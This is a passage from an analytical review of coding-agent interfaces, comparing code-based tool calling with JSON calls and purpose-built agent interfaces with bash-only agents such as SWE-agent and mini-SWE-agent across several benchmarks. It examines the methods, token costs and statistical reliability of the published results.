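The line-break fault could account for the whole discrepancy. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini together passed about 219 fewer entries with code than with JSON in the main test. In the four parallel categories, all 14 models together passed about 220 fewer. If the fault occurred almost entirely on parallel entries, which tend to need longer scripts, the other eleven models together did about equally well with code and JSON on those entries. The totals fit this explanation well, but it remains a guess because Patel and colleagues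 don't publish category scores for each model.

Even on this reading, code didn't help the eleven healthy models with parallel calls. Most of their gain must come from `live_multiple`, a category of 96 real user queries in which PTC leads by 10 points on average. In BFCL, "multiple" means the prompt offers several functions and the model has to pick one. These entries need only one call, so the gain there can't come from combining calls. The result fits Varda and Pai's claim that models handle code better than schemas, but a quirk in how the scorer treats arguments could also produce it. CodeAct's single-call test showed no such general advantage in 2024.

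Each entry in the separate parallel test requires between 7 and 48 calls, such as looking up the population of each country in a list. Code matched or beat JSON in 13 results, but ten of those were ties at 100%. Of the three gains, Sol's came from a single entry, and only GPT-5's was large. GPT-5 scored 71.9% with JSON and 96.9% with code, because it left out JSON calls when an entry needed more than 13.

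To find out whether stronger models have such a limit, Patel and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 even longer lists. With JSON, it made every call up to 70, passed 75% of entries at 72 calls and failed all of them at 100. With PTC, it passed every entry at both 72 and 100. The researchers call this a hard structural limit of native calling, but in their own tests GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 JSON calls. The limit therefore seems specific to Anthropic's models or to the way they write parallel calls. It would also matter less in an ordinary agent, which could make the missing calls in its next turn if it noticed the omission.

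In the parallel test, code starts to save tokens after about 26 calls. PTC has a fixed overhead because the prompt must explain how to use the stubs, while JSON repeats the tool's name and the surrounding syntax for every call. At 48 calls, JSON uses 5,097 tokens and PTC 3,535.

### Long chains

In a chain, each call depends on the result of the previous one. The chaining test has 52 entries with 2 to 20 calls each. In one entry, the model must find the circumference of a circle with radius 7 and then the perimeter of a square whose side equals that circumference.

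Averaged over all chain lengths, six models do better with PTC, seven do worse and GPT-5 ties. Patel and colleagues report that code's advantage grows with chain length, reaching 18.8 points on chains of 12 or more calls. That figure is based on very few tasks, since only ten of the 52 chains have 13 or more calls. Patel and colleagues also write that all five Anthropic models match or exceed their JSON scores in every smaller test, but Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 88.5% to 73.1% in this one.

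The two interfaces don't get equal numbers of model calls in the chaining test. The JSON agent takes another turn for every link, so a 12-link chain needs about a dozen model calls with JSON and one with PTC. Patel and colleagues say their design gives both interfaces the same number of calls per entry, which is plausible for the main test, where a single response decides the result. They attribute code's lead on long chains to the JSON agent's extra turns. Saving turns is a real benefit of composition, but the test can't show that code would still lead if both agents had the same number of calls.

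A more serious problem is that the stubs leave the JSON agent to do arithmetic on its own. When it asks for the circumference, the stub returns the radius of 7 that the agent has just supplied, so the model has to work out 2π × 7 ≈ 43.98 itself before making the next call. The PTC agent also has to know the formula, but it can write `2 * math.pi * 7` and let Python do the arithmetic. Part of code's lead on long chains could therefore come from having a calculator, which an ordinary JSON agent could have as one more tool.

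The same design punishes the most natural use of code, which is to pass one function's result to the next:

```
c = circumference(radius=7)     # returns {"radius": 7}, not 43.98
square_perimeter(side=c)        # wrong argument, so the entry fails
```

With real tools, these two lines would be correct. In this test, a model passes only if it ignores the return value and recomputes it. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark measures how accurately a model fills in arguments and that the results may not carry over to tasks where return values matter. Return values matter in most tasks that agents do in practice.

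PTC was faster on these chains for 13 of the 14 models, typically taking about half the time, although it used 1.5 times as many input tokens. GPT-5, the exception, took 2.8 times as long with code because it reasoned at length before writing its script.

### A crowded catalogue

The last of the smaller tests adds irrelevant tools. Each of its 31 entries appears twice, once with only the schemas it needs and once with 128 schemas in total. With the extra schemas, JSON's average falls by 2.3 points and PTC's rises by 5.5, which Patel and colleagues present as a sign of PTC's robustness.

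Almost all of PTC's rise comes from the three models with the line-break fault. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, rose from 45.2% to 80.6% when its prompt contained 128 schemas. Unrelated tools seem unlikely to help a model choose the right one, so the larger prompt may have triggered the fault less often. PTC's average hardly changed for the other eleven models. With 128 schemas, JSON still had the higher average, at about 81% against PTC's 78%, and its decline of 2.3 points is less than one entry per model.

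Neither interface did much worse with the extra schemas, but this was an easy test because those schemas came from unrelated domains. Anthropic reports that agents with many tools most often fail by confusing ones with similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`.

A third condition, in which the model had to find its tools in a file system, did much worse. Its average accuracy fell from about 54% to 22% when the catalogue grew. Patel and colleagues included this condition only as a reference point and say the industry doesn't work this way. But Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (November 2025) recommends this type of design, with one file per tool, which the agent opens when it needs the tool. The two set-ups may differ in important details, but the result suggests that hiding tools in files to save tokens can reduce accuracy if the model fails to find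 them.

### With real tools

Tests with tools that return real results are rarer. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, February 2026) compared an ordinary MCP agent with a code-executing one on MCP-Bench, a benchmark of tasks for live MCP servers. The test used 10 of the benchmark's 28 servers, covering areas such as weather, unit conversion, Wikipedia and scientific computing. Of its 34 tasks, 20 need one server, ten need two and four need three. Both agents attempted each task with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and three judges based on GPT-4o scored the results.

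The code agent used fewer tokens and took less time on average. It usually finished after one script, while the ordinary agent often took dozens of turns. However, the code agent had more very slow runs, mostly because it spent a long time searching for tools. The two agents scored similarly on tasks that used one or two servers. On some three-server tasks the code agent scored lower, typically because its script left out a conditional branch that the ordinary agent discovered by working step by step.

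The code agent did relatively well on arithmetic, unit conversion and tasks where one result leads to many independent calls. The ordinary agent sometimes did better with Wikipedia and Reddit, where it had to read each result before deciding what to look for next. This matches the invoice example, in which a program misses an unexpected label that a reader would catch.

Felendler and colleagues present these results in charts without giving the values in the text, so the size of the savings is uncertain. Composition also accounts for only part of the savings, because the code agent looked up only the tool definitions it needed, while the ordinary agent had all of them in its prompt from the start. With only four tasks, the finding about three servers is tentative. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote adequate scripts here, although both did badly with code in the test by Patel and colleagues. In this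 study, the code agent received its error messages and could revise a failed script.

Few tests of this kind have used newer models. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) compares code with tool calls for robots controlled by GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship. According to its title, code had a 14% higher success rate and used 65% fewer tokens. Both agents were limited to 40 model calls, or 100 for the longest tasks, but the budget didn't limit how many robot actions each call could trigger. As in CodeAct, code did better partly because calls were limited. The code agent also chose which feedback to look at, which saves tokens independently of composition. On office tasks, Mak and colleagues found that PTC used fewer tokens than direct calls, with similar or slightly better scores.

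### What the token claims measure

The largest reported savings come from vendors' announcements. In *Code execution with MCP*, Anthropic describes a request to fetch a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attach it to a record in Salesforce, a sales database. With direct calls, the transcript passes through the model twice, first as a result and then as an argument, which can add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. The model also has to read the definitions of every connected tool. Anthropic states that using code reduces usage from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, "a time and cost saving of 98.7%". The figure comes from one worked example, and Anthropic gives no method, benchmark or success rate. A token count alone also doesn't show how long a task takes.

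*Code Mode*, a later Cloudflare post by Carey, describes a server that replaces the more than 2,500 operations of Cloudflare's own API with two tools, one for searching the API's description and one for running code against it. Definitions for all the operations would take 1.17 million tokens, while the two tools take about 1,000, an even larger reduction of 99.9%. This figure covers only the definitions and leaves out what the agent reads when it searches. Nobody measured whether agents complete more or fewer tasks this way. The baseline is also unrealistic, because 1.17 million tokens wouldn't fit into the input of most models.

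Much of this saving doesn't require code actions, because an agent that makes JSON calls can also look up tools on demand. In the same announcement as PTC, Anthropic introduced a search tool that cut the tokens used before any work began from about 77,000 to 8,700 for a catalogue of more than 50 tools. In Anthropic's internal tests with large catalogues, it also raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. A fair test of PTC should therefore give the JSON agent tool search as well.

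Where Anthropic measured PTC on sets of tasks, the savings were much smaller. The table puts these results beside the two headline claims.

| Published by | What was compared | Effect on tokens or cost | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One worked example | 98.7% fewer tokens | Not measured |
| Carey | Size of tool definitions | 99.9% fewer tokens | Not measured |
| Anthropic | Complex research tasks | 37% fewer tokens | Gains of 3 to 5 points on two benchmarks |
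| Anthropic | Project-management benchmark with 75 tools | About 38% fewer billed input tokens | No change |
| Anthropic | Two web-research benchmarks | 24% fewer input tokens | 11% better on average |
| Anthropic | Customer requests with 10 to 49 tools | Typically 20–40% fewer tokens | Not reported |
| Anthropic | τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks | About 8% higher cost | No change |

The two benchmarks in the third row are an internal test of knowledge retrieval, where accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5%, and GAIA, where it rose from 46.5% to 51.2%. Anthropic doesn't name the model or give the number of tasks, so it's unclear how much of either gain is due to chance. The figures come from the company that sells the feature, but they are somewhat more credible because the last row reports an unfavorable result. In τ²-bench the agent makes only one or two calls per turn, each depending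 on the one before, so there is little to combine, and the overhead of writing scripts and starting the sandbox outweighs the savings.

Anthropic and OpenAI now both recommend code when a program can filter or summarise many results, and direct calls when the model has to reason about each result before it acts. OpenAI gives no savings figure and tells developers to start with direct calls and compare the two on their own tasks. Cloudflare goes further with its portals, which are gateways that connect agents to several MCP servers at once. *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026) has listed code as the default on every portal since March 2026.

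## Why did a purpose-built interface beat a plain shell in 2024?

The purpose-built interface won mainly because the models of the time were bad at editing files with ordinary shell commands. On 300 real bug reports, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% with the purpose-built commands and 11% with the shell alone. Removing only the special editing command eliminated the entire lead.

The programs in the previous section could mostly call only the tools in a catalogue, while a shell has no such list. Even so, the strongest early evidence that agents need more than a shell came from *SWE-agent*, which a Princeton group presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. The group argued that language models are a new kind of computer user with their own weaknesses. A programmer who accidentally prints a thousand lines can ignore them, but a model has to process them all, and they may distract it.

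### What the interface added to the shell

SWE-agent works in a Linux container that holds a copy of the repository. In each turn, the model writes a short comment on its plan, followed by one command. The command can be almost any shell command or one of the ten special commands that make up the agent-computer interface (ACI). The prompt explicitly permits `find`, `grep` and `cat`, and rules out only interactive programs such as `vim`.

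The agent therefore kept its shell, and the experiment compared a shell plus an agent-computer interface (ACI) with a shell alone. The range of available actions therefore can't explain the difference in results. From the fifth turn on, the agent's two most common actions were `edit`, an ACI command, and `python`, an ordinary shell command that it used to run its test scripts.

In one published run, the agent worked on a bug in the Python library `requests`, which was turning the method name `b'GET'` into the literal text `"b'GET'"`, so servers answered with a "not found" error. The agent located the file with `find_file` and opened it in the file viewer, which shows 100 numbered lines at a time, along with the file's path and the number of lines above and below. From there, the agent can scroll or jump to a line. In a plain shell, `cat` prints the whole file, and an agent that wants the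 next hundred lines has to work out the line numbers and enter another command.

Next, the agent searched the file for `builtin_str` and found it on lines 16 and 428. If a search finds more than 50 results, the command returns only a request for a narrower query. Princeton NLP's own summary of the design, *Agent Computer Interface (ACI)*, says the directory search lists only the files with a match, because showing more context around each match confused the model.

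The agent then jumped to line 428 and replaced it. Without its comment line, the edit was:

```
edit 428:428
        if isinstance(method, bytes):
            method = method.decode('ascii')
        method = builtin_str(method)
end_of_edit
```

Before accepting an edit to a Python file, the harness runs a linter, a program that checks code without executing it, to find syntax errors, bad indentation and undefined names. If the edit introduces such an error, the harness undoes the edit and shows the model the error, the code as it would have looked, and the original. Otherwise, the viewer displays the changed lines. The check can block a valid change made in steps. For example, the agent can't remove a function's argument before removing every use of it, unless it does both in one edit, because any leftover use counts as an undefined name.

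In a plain shell, the same change could look like this:

```
sed -i "428c\\
        if isinstance(method, bytes):\\
            method = method.decode('ascii')\\
        method = builtin_str(method)" requests/sessions.py
```

One `sed` call is enough for this multi-line edit, although the Princeton group wrote that such edits take several. But the command is easy to get wrong, because every line except the last needs extra backslashes and the quotation marks around the text must not clash with those inside it. The command prints nothing when it works, and if the line number is wrong, it overwrites the wrong code without warning.

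The harness also shortens the history by keeping the last five outputs in full and replacing each older one with a line such as "Old output omitted (101 lines)". If a command succeeds without printing anything, the harness adds a message saying so, because models otherwise spent extra turns checking whether the command had worked. The prompt also contains practical tips and, as a demonstration, a complete record of an earlier task that the agent solved.

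### How large was the gain?

The full SWE-bench has 2,294 issues from 12 Python projects. SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 relatively self-contained bug fixes. The retrieval rows in the table come from an older method, in which a search program picks relevant files and the model writes a patch without running anything. Costs are averages for solved tasks.

| Agent | Model | Full SWE-bench | Lite | Cost on Lite |
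|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.31% | 2.67% | $0.13 |
| Retrieval | Claude 3 Opus | 3.79% | 4.33% | $0.25 |
| Shell alone, no demonstration | GPT-4 Turbo | – | 7.33% | $0.79 |
| Shell alone, with demonstration | GPT-4 Turbo | – | 11.00% | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4 Turbo | 12.47% | 18.00% | $1.67 |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3 Opus | 10.46% | 13.00% | $2.18 |

The paper's abstract compares SWE-agent's 12.5% with the previous best of 3.8%, which came from retrieval, so the difference includes the benefit of letting the model act at all. With GPT-4 Turbo on Lite, moving from retrieval to a plain shell added 8.3 points, and adding the ACI and its context management gave another 7.0.

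However, the introduction to *SWE-agent* puts the gain over the shell at 10.7 points, and later work repeats this figure. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, for instance, cite it as the gain from the ACI on SWE-bench. It applies to Lite, and it is the difference between 18.00% and 7.33%. SWE-agent had a demonstration in that comparison and the shell agent had none. The fairer comparisons are within each row of this table:

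| | Shell alone | Shell plus ACI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a demonstration | 11.0% | 18.0% | 7.0 points |
| Without a demonstration | 7.3% | 16.3% | 9.0 points |

The ACI therefore added 7 to 9 points. The rest of the 10.7-point gap comes from giving only one agent a demonstration. The demonstration helped the shell agent more (3.7 points against 1.7), although GPT-4 Turbo must have seen far more Bash than SWE-agent commands in training. The Princeton group thought that demonstrations mostly teach a model to format its commands properly, which a shell agent also has to do. But with a demonstration the shell agent solved 11 more tasks and SWE-agent 5 more, so the difference could be chance.

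The 7-point gap is probably real. The agent with the purpose-built interface solved 54 tasks, and the agent with the plain shell solved 33. Even in the least favourable case, where the two agents solved none of the same tasks, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 1 to 13 points.

It is harder to know how far the result generalises, because the shell baseline covers only one model. SWE-agent also did well with Claude 3 Opus, and the Princeton group concluded that the interface transfers to other models. But nobody ran Claude 3 Opus with a plain shell in this study, so that model's score shows only that SWE-agent beat retrieval. The $4 limit per task also held Claude back. When a run reached the limit, the harness submitted whatever edits existed, which happened in slightly more than half of Claude's runs on the full benchmark.

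Tuning probably favoured the ACI too. The group refined the ACI's commands and tips by reading failed runs on development tasks and fixing what went wrong, but adapted the shell baseline from InterCode, an earlier system. A few weeks of work on the shell agent's prompt might have narrowed the gap. The development tasks were separate from those in the table, though, so the ACI's score isn't inflated by tuning on the test tasks.

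### Which parts made the difference?

To find out, the group changed one part of SWE-agent at a time and reran GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite each time. The full system scores 18.0%.

| Part | Change | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | No syntax check | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| Editor | Ordinary shell commands | 10.3% | −7.7 |
| Search | One result at a time | 12.0% | −6.0 |
| Search | Ordinary shell commands | 15.7% | −2.3 |
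| File viewer | 30 lines at a time | 14.3% | −3.7 |
| File viewer | Whole file at once | 12.7% | −5.3 |
| Demonstration | None | 16.3% | −1.7 |

The editor mattered most. Without it, SWE-agent solved 31 tasks, two fewer than the plain shell with a demonstration, even though it still had the viewer and the search commands. Those tools seem to have helped little unless the model could also edit reliably. Of the 7.7 points the editor added, 4.7 came from editing in one step and seeing the result, and 3.0 from rejecting edits that break the syntax.

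An ACI isn't automatically better than a shell, and a badly chosen one can lower the agent's score by nearly as much as a good one raises it. The group also built a search that worked like the one in a programmer's editor, with `next` and `prev` commands to step through the matches. With it, the agent scored 3.7 points lower than with plain `grep` and `find`. The score also fell when the viewer showed a smaller window or the whole file.

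Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The group ran the full system six times on Lite. An average run solved 17.9% of tasks, and 23.9% were solved in at least one of two runs, so two identical runs disagree on about 36 of the 300 tasks. By the formula in the first section, the standard error of a difference is then about 2 points, which makes any difference below 4 points doubtful. The differences for the syntax check, shell search, the 30-line window and the demonstration are all below that threshold. The threshold is cautious, because the six runs varied less than this standard error implies, with all totals between 17.3% and 18.7%.

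In its tuning runs, the group compared ways of handling old output on 37 development tasks, with five attempts at each. With a 100-line viewer and the same settings otherwise, GPT-4 Turbo scored 15.1% when it saw only the last five outputs and 14.1% when it saw the full history, a difference of about a third of a task per run. Claude 3 Opus scored 5.4% with the full history and 8.1% without it. Doubling the viewer's window to 200 lines lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score much more, from 15.1% to 10.8%.

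A later test suggests that the main benefit of hiding old output is lower cost. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) ran SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified with five model configurations, keeping either all tool outputs or only the last ten. In preliminary runs, tool output made up around 84% of the tokens in an average turn. Hiding the older outputs reduced the cost per task by 51% to 57% in four configurations and by 10% in the fifth. The success rate rose slightly in three configurations and fell in two, but the only significant change was a 4-point drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning enabled.

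### Were the failures the model's fault or the shell's?

The Princeton group counted errors mainly in runs with the ACI. For the plain shell, it described typical problems but didn't say how often they occurred. Some of the best-known failures in the paper happened with the ACI's special commands, so the plain shell can't have caused them.

Repeated failed edits are the clearest case. Even with the purpose-built editor, the linter rejected at least one of GPT-4 Turbo's edits on 1,185 of the 2,294 tasks. The median on those tasks was three rejections, and the maximum was 33. An attempt to edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one rejection.

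The researchers used another model, GPT-4o, to sort 248 failed runs on Lite by cause. It attributed 23.4% of them to edit loops, in which the agent kept submitting broken edits until it gave up or ran out of money. That is about 58 tasks, nearly three times SWE-agent's 21-task lead over the plain shell. Another 52.0% of the failures were patches that didn't fix the bug or fixed only the reported example. These labels are approximate, since the researchers checked them on 15 runs and agreed with 87%.

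If an agent sees its syntax error, the resulting code and the original, and still submits the same broken edit, the shell didn't cause the problem. But this weakness did more harm in a plain shell, which accepted broken edits without reporting the error. The model might discover the mistake only several turns later, after building more changes on top of it. To replace a few lines, the model also had to write a difficult `sed` command or rewrite the whole file, and both methods made mistakes more likely.

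When the editor-style search tool returned many matches, the agent called `next` until it had looked at every one, which could use up its budget or fill its context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. In the plain shell, agents wandered through folders with long chains of `cd`, `ls` and `cat`, or ran a broad `grep` that returned many irrelevant lines. Persisting with a fruitless search is a fault of the model, whatever tool it uses.

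Flooded context is more a problem with the shell itself, because `cat` and `grep` print everything by default. That suits a person who can skim, but not a model that has to process each line again on every later turn. Still, in the same shell, `grep -l` lists only the names of matching files, `head` limits the output, and a Python command can check a file's syntax. A model that used these habitually could have reproduced much of the ACI by itself, but GPT-4 Turbo evidently didn't do so reliably.

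Most of the ACI's advantage therefore came from compensating for weaknesses in the model. That advantage should shrink as models learn to write correct edits, recover from errors and limit their own output. Yang and colleagues call the paper's conclusion "partly stale" for a related reason, since mini-SWE-agent, a later agent with only Bash, has achieved competitive scores.

The line-number editor, the most valuable part in 2024, has also fallen out of favour. *SWE-Edit* (2026) uses an Anthropic harness with a shell and a file editor as its baseline, and describes it as current best practice. In that harness, the model edits a file by quoting the exact text to replace and supplying the new text. It no longer has to get line numbers right, and if it misquotes the old text, the edit fails visibly instead of overwriting the wrong lines.

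## How did bash-only agents catch up?

Bash-only agents caught up mainly because models became much better at working in a shell. Mini-SWE-agent, a minimal agent from the team that built SWE-agent, solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified in July 2025. By September 2026, newer models in the same simple loop reached 97%. Mini-SWE-agent usually scores within a few points of agents with specialised tools when they use the same model. However, its prompt includes some lessons from SWE-agent's purpose-built interface, and its highest scores come from a benchmark that models have partly memorised.

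### How mini-SWE-agent works

SWE-agent gave the model ten special commands in addition to the shell. Mini-SWE-agent gives it only Bash. The class that runs the agent has about 100 lines of Python, according to PyPI's *Mini SWE Agent* page. That figure excludes the code that connects to models and containers. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts the whole agent at about 9,000 lines.

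When SWE-bench (2025) published its results for GPT-5, it included the agent's code and prompt. In simplified form, the loop is:

```
history = [instructions, task]
while steps < 250 and cost < 3.00:
    reply = model(history)
    command = find_bash_block(reply)
    result = run_in_new_process(command, timeout=60)
    history += [reply, shorten(result)]
    if is_submission(result):
        break
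```

In each turn, the model explains its plan and writes one command block, which contains a single command or several joined with `&&` or `||`. If it writes no block or more than one, the harness returns an error message and the model tries again.

Every command runs in a new process, so only changes to files carry over from one command to the next. If the agent runs `cd src` in one turn and `ls` in the next, `ls` lists the original folder. To list the contents of `src`, it has to run `cd src && ls`. This is slightly awkward for the model, but a command that hangs can't disable the shell for the rest of the run. Running each command separately also makes the agent easy to move into a container, because only the function that runs the command has to change.

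SWE-agent hid all but the last five outputs, whereas mini-SWE-agent appends each new message to the history and never removes anything. To submit its work, it prints a fixed phrase followed by a list of its changes to the code.

Version 1 read commands from plain text, so it worked even with models that couldn't make tool calls. Since version 2, the agent has sent each command as a structured call to a single Bash tool. The SWE-bench maintainers also changed the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from zero (where the model allowed it) for version 1 to the default for version 2.

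### What remained of the purpose-built interface

Mini-SWE-agent's prompt and feedback do part of the work that SWE-agent's special commands did. If a command prints 10,000 characters or more, the model sees only the first and last 5,000, with advice to use `head`, `tail` or a narrower search. Each result includes the command's return code, a number that normally indicates success or failure, so the model doesn't have to guess what an empty output means. The prompt recommends reproducing the bug, fixing it and running the reproduction script again. It also supplies ready-made commands for viewing and editing files, which GPT-4 Turbo had found difficult:

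```
nl -ba filename.py | sed -n '10,20p'                  # view lines 10 to 20
sed -i '1,10s/old_string/new_string/g' filename.py    # edit lines 1 to 10
```

These aids don't replace SWE-agent's editor. The harness doesn't check syntax after an edit, and `sed` reports success even when it can't find the text to replace. In 2024, removing the special editor alone eliminated SWE-agent's lead, so newer models must be much better at making edits in a shell or at detecting failed ones. The better prompt may have helped too.

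### Scores with newer models

When Anthropic described its own coding agent for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no model had passed 50% on SWE-bench Verified. In July 2025, the SWE-bench team announced that mini-SWE-agent had scored 65%. A month later, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were level when run in the same agent. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 led the bash-only leaderboard with 76.8%, according to Willison. That was about 4 points below the best score from any system at the time, 80.9%.

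The newest results come from Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. Its SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, last updated on 1 September 2026, includes these scores with mini-SWE-agent:

| Anthropic model | Score | OpenAI model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | GPT-5 | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | GPT-5.2 | 75.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.0% | GPT-5.4 | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | GPT-5.5 | 82.6% |
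| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro came second overall with 96.4%. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the benchmark because scores are so close to the maximum.

The weakest model on the list, Command A, solved only 7.8% of the tasks with the same agent, so the choice of model matters far more than anything in the harness. But none of the 88 runs uses a model as old as GPT-4 Turbo, so it is unclear how much that model would have gained from the better prompt alone.

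The 250-step limit probably has little effect on these scores. In SWE-bench's own runs, most models that solved a task did so within 50 steps. GPT-5 gained little after 30 steps, and Claude Sonnet 4 levelled off at around 100. Failed runs last much longer than successful ones, so the cost of a bash-only agent depends heavily on how soon it stops a failing run.

### Comparisons with the same model

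Testing whether bash is as good as specialised tools requires running the same model in both harnesses. Rising scores alone don't prove it, because specialised tools might have helped the newer models too. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists same-model scores from February 2026 on its page *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, which includes OpenHands, a much larger open-source coding agent.

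| Model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | OpenHands | SWE-agent's lead over mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | 78.2% | 79.0% | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.4% | 76.0% | 74.6% | +7.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 70.4% | 74.8% | 71.0% | +4.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.4% | 74.2% | 70.6% | +3.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 70.8% | 73.2% | – | +2.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 71.1% | 70.6% | 71.3% | −0.5 |

SWE-agent leads by 3 points on average, compared with 7 to 9 points over the plain shell in 2024. OpenHands leads by less than 2. The figures are second-hand, and any single difference could be due to chance, but SWE-agent is ahead in five of the six comparisons. Specialised tools probably still helped a little at that point.

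SWE-agent's largest lead, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, is doubtful. In other published runs, the same model scored 70.0% to 72.8% with mini-SWE-agent, which would reduce the lead to 3 to 6 points. The agent's version and the model's reasoning settings can evidently change a score as much as the specialised tools do.

Vals AI also ran two models in commercial coding agents, and here both models scored higher with the bash-only mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% with mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% with Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with mini-SWE-agent, 76.4% with OpenAI's Codex and 76.2% with Factory. If we treat the runs as independent, the 2.8-point lead over Claude Code could easily be due to chance, but the 6.2-point lead over Codex probably isn't.

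But mini-SWE-agent cost much more to run. With Claude Opus 4.8, it cost $1.92 per task, compared with $0.67 for Claude Code, and took about four times as long. With GPT-5.5, it cost $1.36 per task, compared with $0.65 for Codex. The large differences in time suggest the models did less work per task in the commercial agents, perhaps because they ran at lower reasoning settings. The scores may therefore reflect how long the models worked as well as which tools they had.

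### Why bash became the standard for comparing models

The SWE-bench maintainers originally wanted to compare models, but their leaderboard had come to compare whole systems. Some entries were simple agents, while others retrieved relevant code in advance, made several attempts at each task or used a second model to review patches. A high score could come from a better model or a more elaborate system, so the maintainers ran every model in the same small bash-only agent. The bash-only results are now the default view of SWE-bench Verified.

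The maintainers fix faults and clarify the prompt, but don't tune the agent to raise its scores. Testing a model this way can also be cheap. A complete run of GPT-5-mini cost $18 and took about an hour and a half. Vals AI chose the same agent for similar reasons, but acknowledged that a given model might do better with a different harness.

The comparison isn't neutral even though every model uses the same interface. Vals AI notes that models that do well on the benchmark also tend to be good at using the command line. Willison points out that a shared prompt is fair but doesn't show how much a model would gain from a harness or prompt designed for it. The leaderboard also gives developers a reason to train their models on bash, which may explain part of the rise in scores.

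The choice of bash therefore isn't evidence that bash is the best interface. The mini-SWE-agent team claims only that an agent 100 times simpler than SWE-agent works "nearly as well". It recommends SWE-agent for research on tools and mini-SWE-agent for almost everything else.

### Agents that write their own tools

A model that can write programs can also write the specialised tools it lacks. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Live-SWE-agent*, tested whether encouraging models to do this helps. Their agent is mini-SWE-agent with two additions. The initial prompt includes instructions, with examples, for saving a tool as a script and running it. After every command, the harness adds a reminder to consider whether a new or improved tool would help.

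The tools that Live-SWE-agent writes have no schemas. It runs them from Bash like any other script, so it is still a bash-only agent. The ordinary mini-SWE-agent could write the same scripts, so the experiment tests the effect of asking for them.

Some of the scripts resemble the commands that SWE-agent's designers wrote by hand. One edits a file and, unlike `sed`, prints a warning if it can't find the old text. Another searches code, skips irrelevant folders and stops after 20 matches. It also shows the code around each match, which SWE-agent deliberately left out. Other scripts suit a single project. For a library-catalogue program, the agent wrote a script to display bibliographic records in MARC format, a tool that developers would be unlikely to include in a general set.

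The next table shows results on SWE-bench Verified. Xia and colleagues reused scores for mini-SWE-agent instead of running it again, so the last column gives scores from Vals AI's separate runs of that agent.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Gain | mini-SWE-agent, run by Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | +3.2 | 60.8% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | +3.4 | 69.0% |
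| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | +4.8 | 70.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | +3.2 | 76.4% |

The gain averages 3.7 points with the reused scores but 2.0 with Vals AI's scores. For GPT-5, Vals AI's run of the ordinary agent scores higher than Live-SWE-agent. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 are also unclear. The Live-SWE-agent project reported 79.2% in November 2025, above the 76.8% on the bash-only leaderboard, but in an April 2026 comparison listed in Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (Score)*, the ordinary agent leads 76.2% to 74.6%. Encouraging agents to write tools may help somewhat, but the effect is hardly larger than the variation between runs. Doing so adds little to the cost for most models, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from $0.56 to $0.68 per task.

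Xia and colleagues also ran smaller tests on 50 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62% with the ordinary mini-SWE-agent, 64% with the instructions about tools added, and 76% when it also received the reminder after every step. The reminder may be useful, since the model solved six more tasks with it, but its true effect is probably smaller, because over all 500 tasks the two additions together raised the model's score by 4.8 points, compared with 14 in the 50-task test.

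Asking GPT-5-nano, the weakest model in these tests, to write tools lowered its score from 44% to 14%, because it didn't understand why it should write them and often got stuck in a loop. That is a drop of 15 tasks out of 50, which is too large to attribute to chance. Claude-instant-1 may have had a similar problem with programs in the CodeAct experiment. Xia and colleagues conclude that stronger models gain more, but there is little evidence for this beyond GPT-5-nano's result. GPT-5-mini lost 2 percentage points on the 50 tasks and gained 3.2 on the full set.

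### Flawed and memorised tasks

Scores near 100% are suspicious because some of SWE-bench Verified's tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that the model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

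In 49 of these tasks, the tests require a particular implementation. One task is to change `pylint`, a Python code checker, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In 26 others, the tests check behaviour that the description leaves out. For example, one description covers a single bug in a maths library, but the tests check fixes for three. The remaining seven tasks have various other faults.

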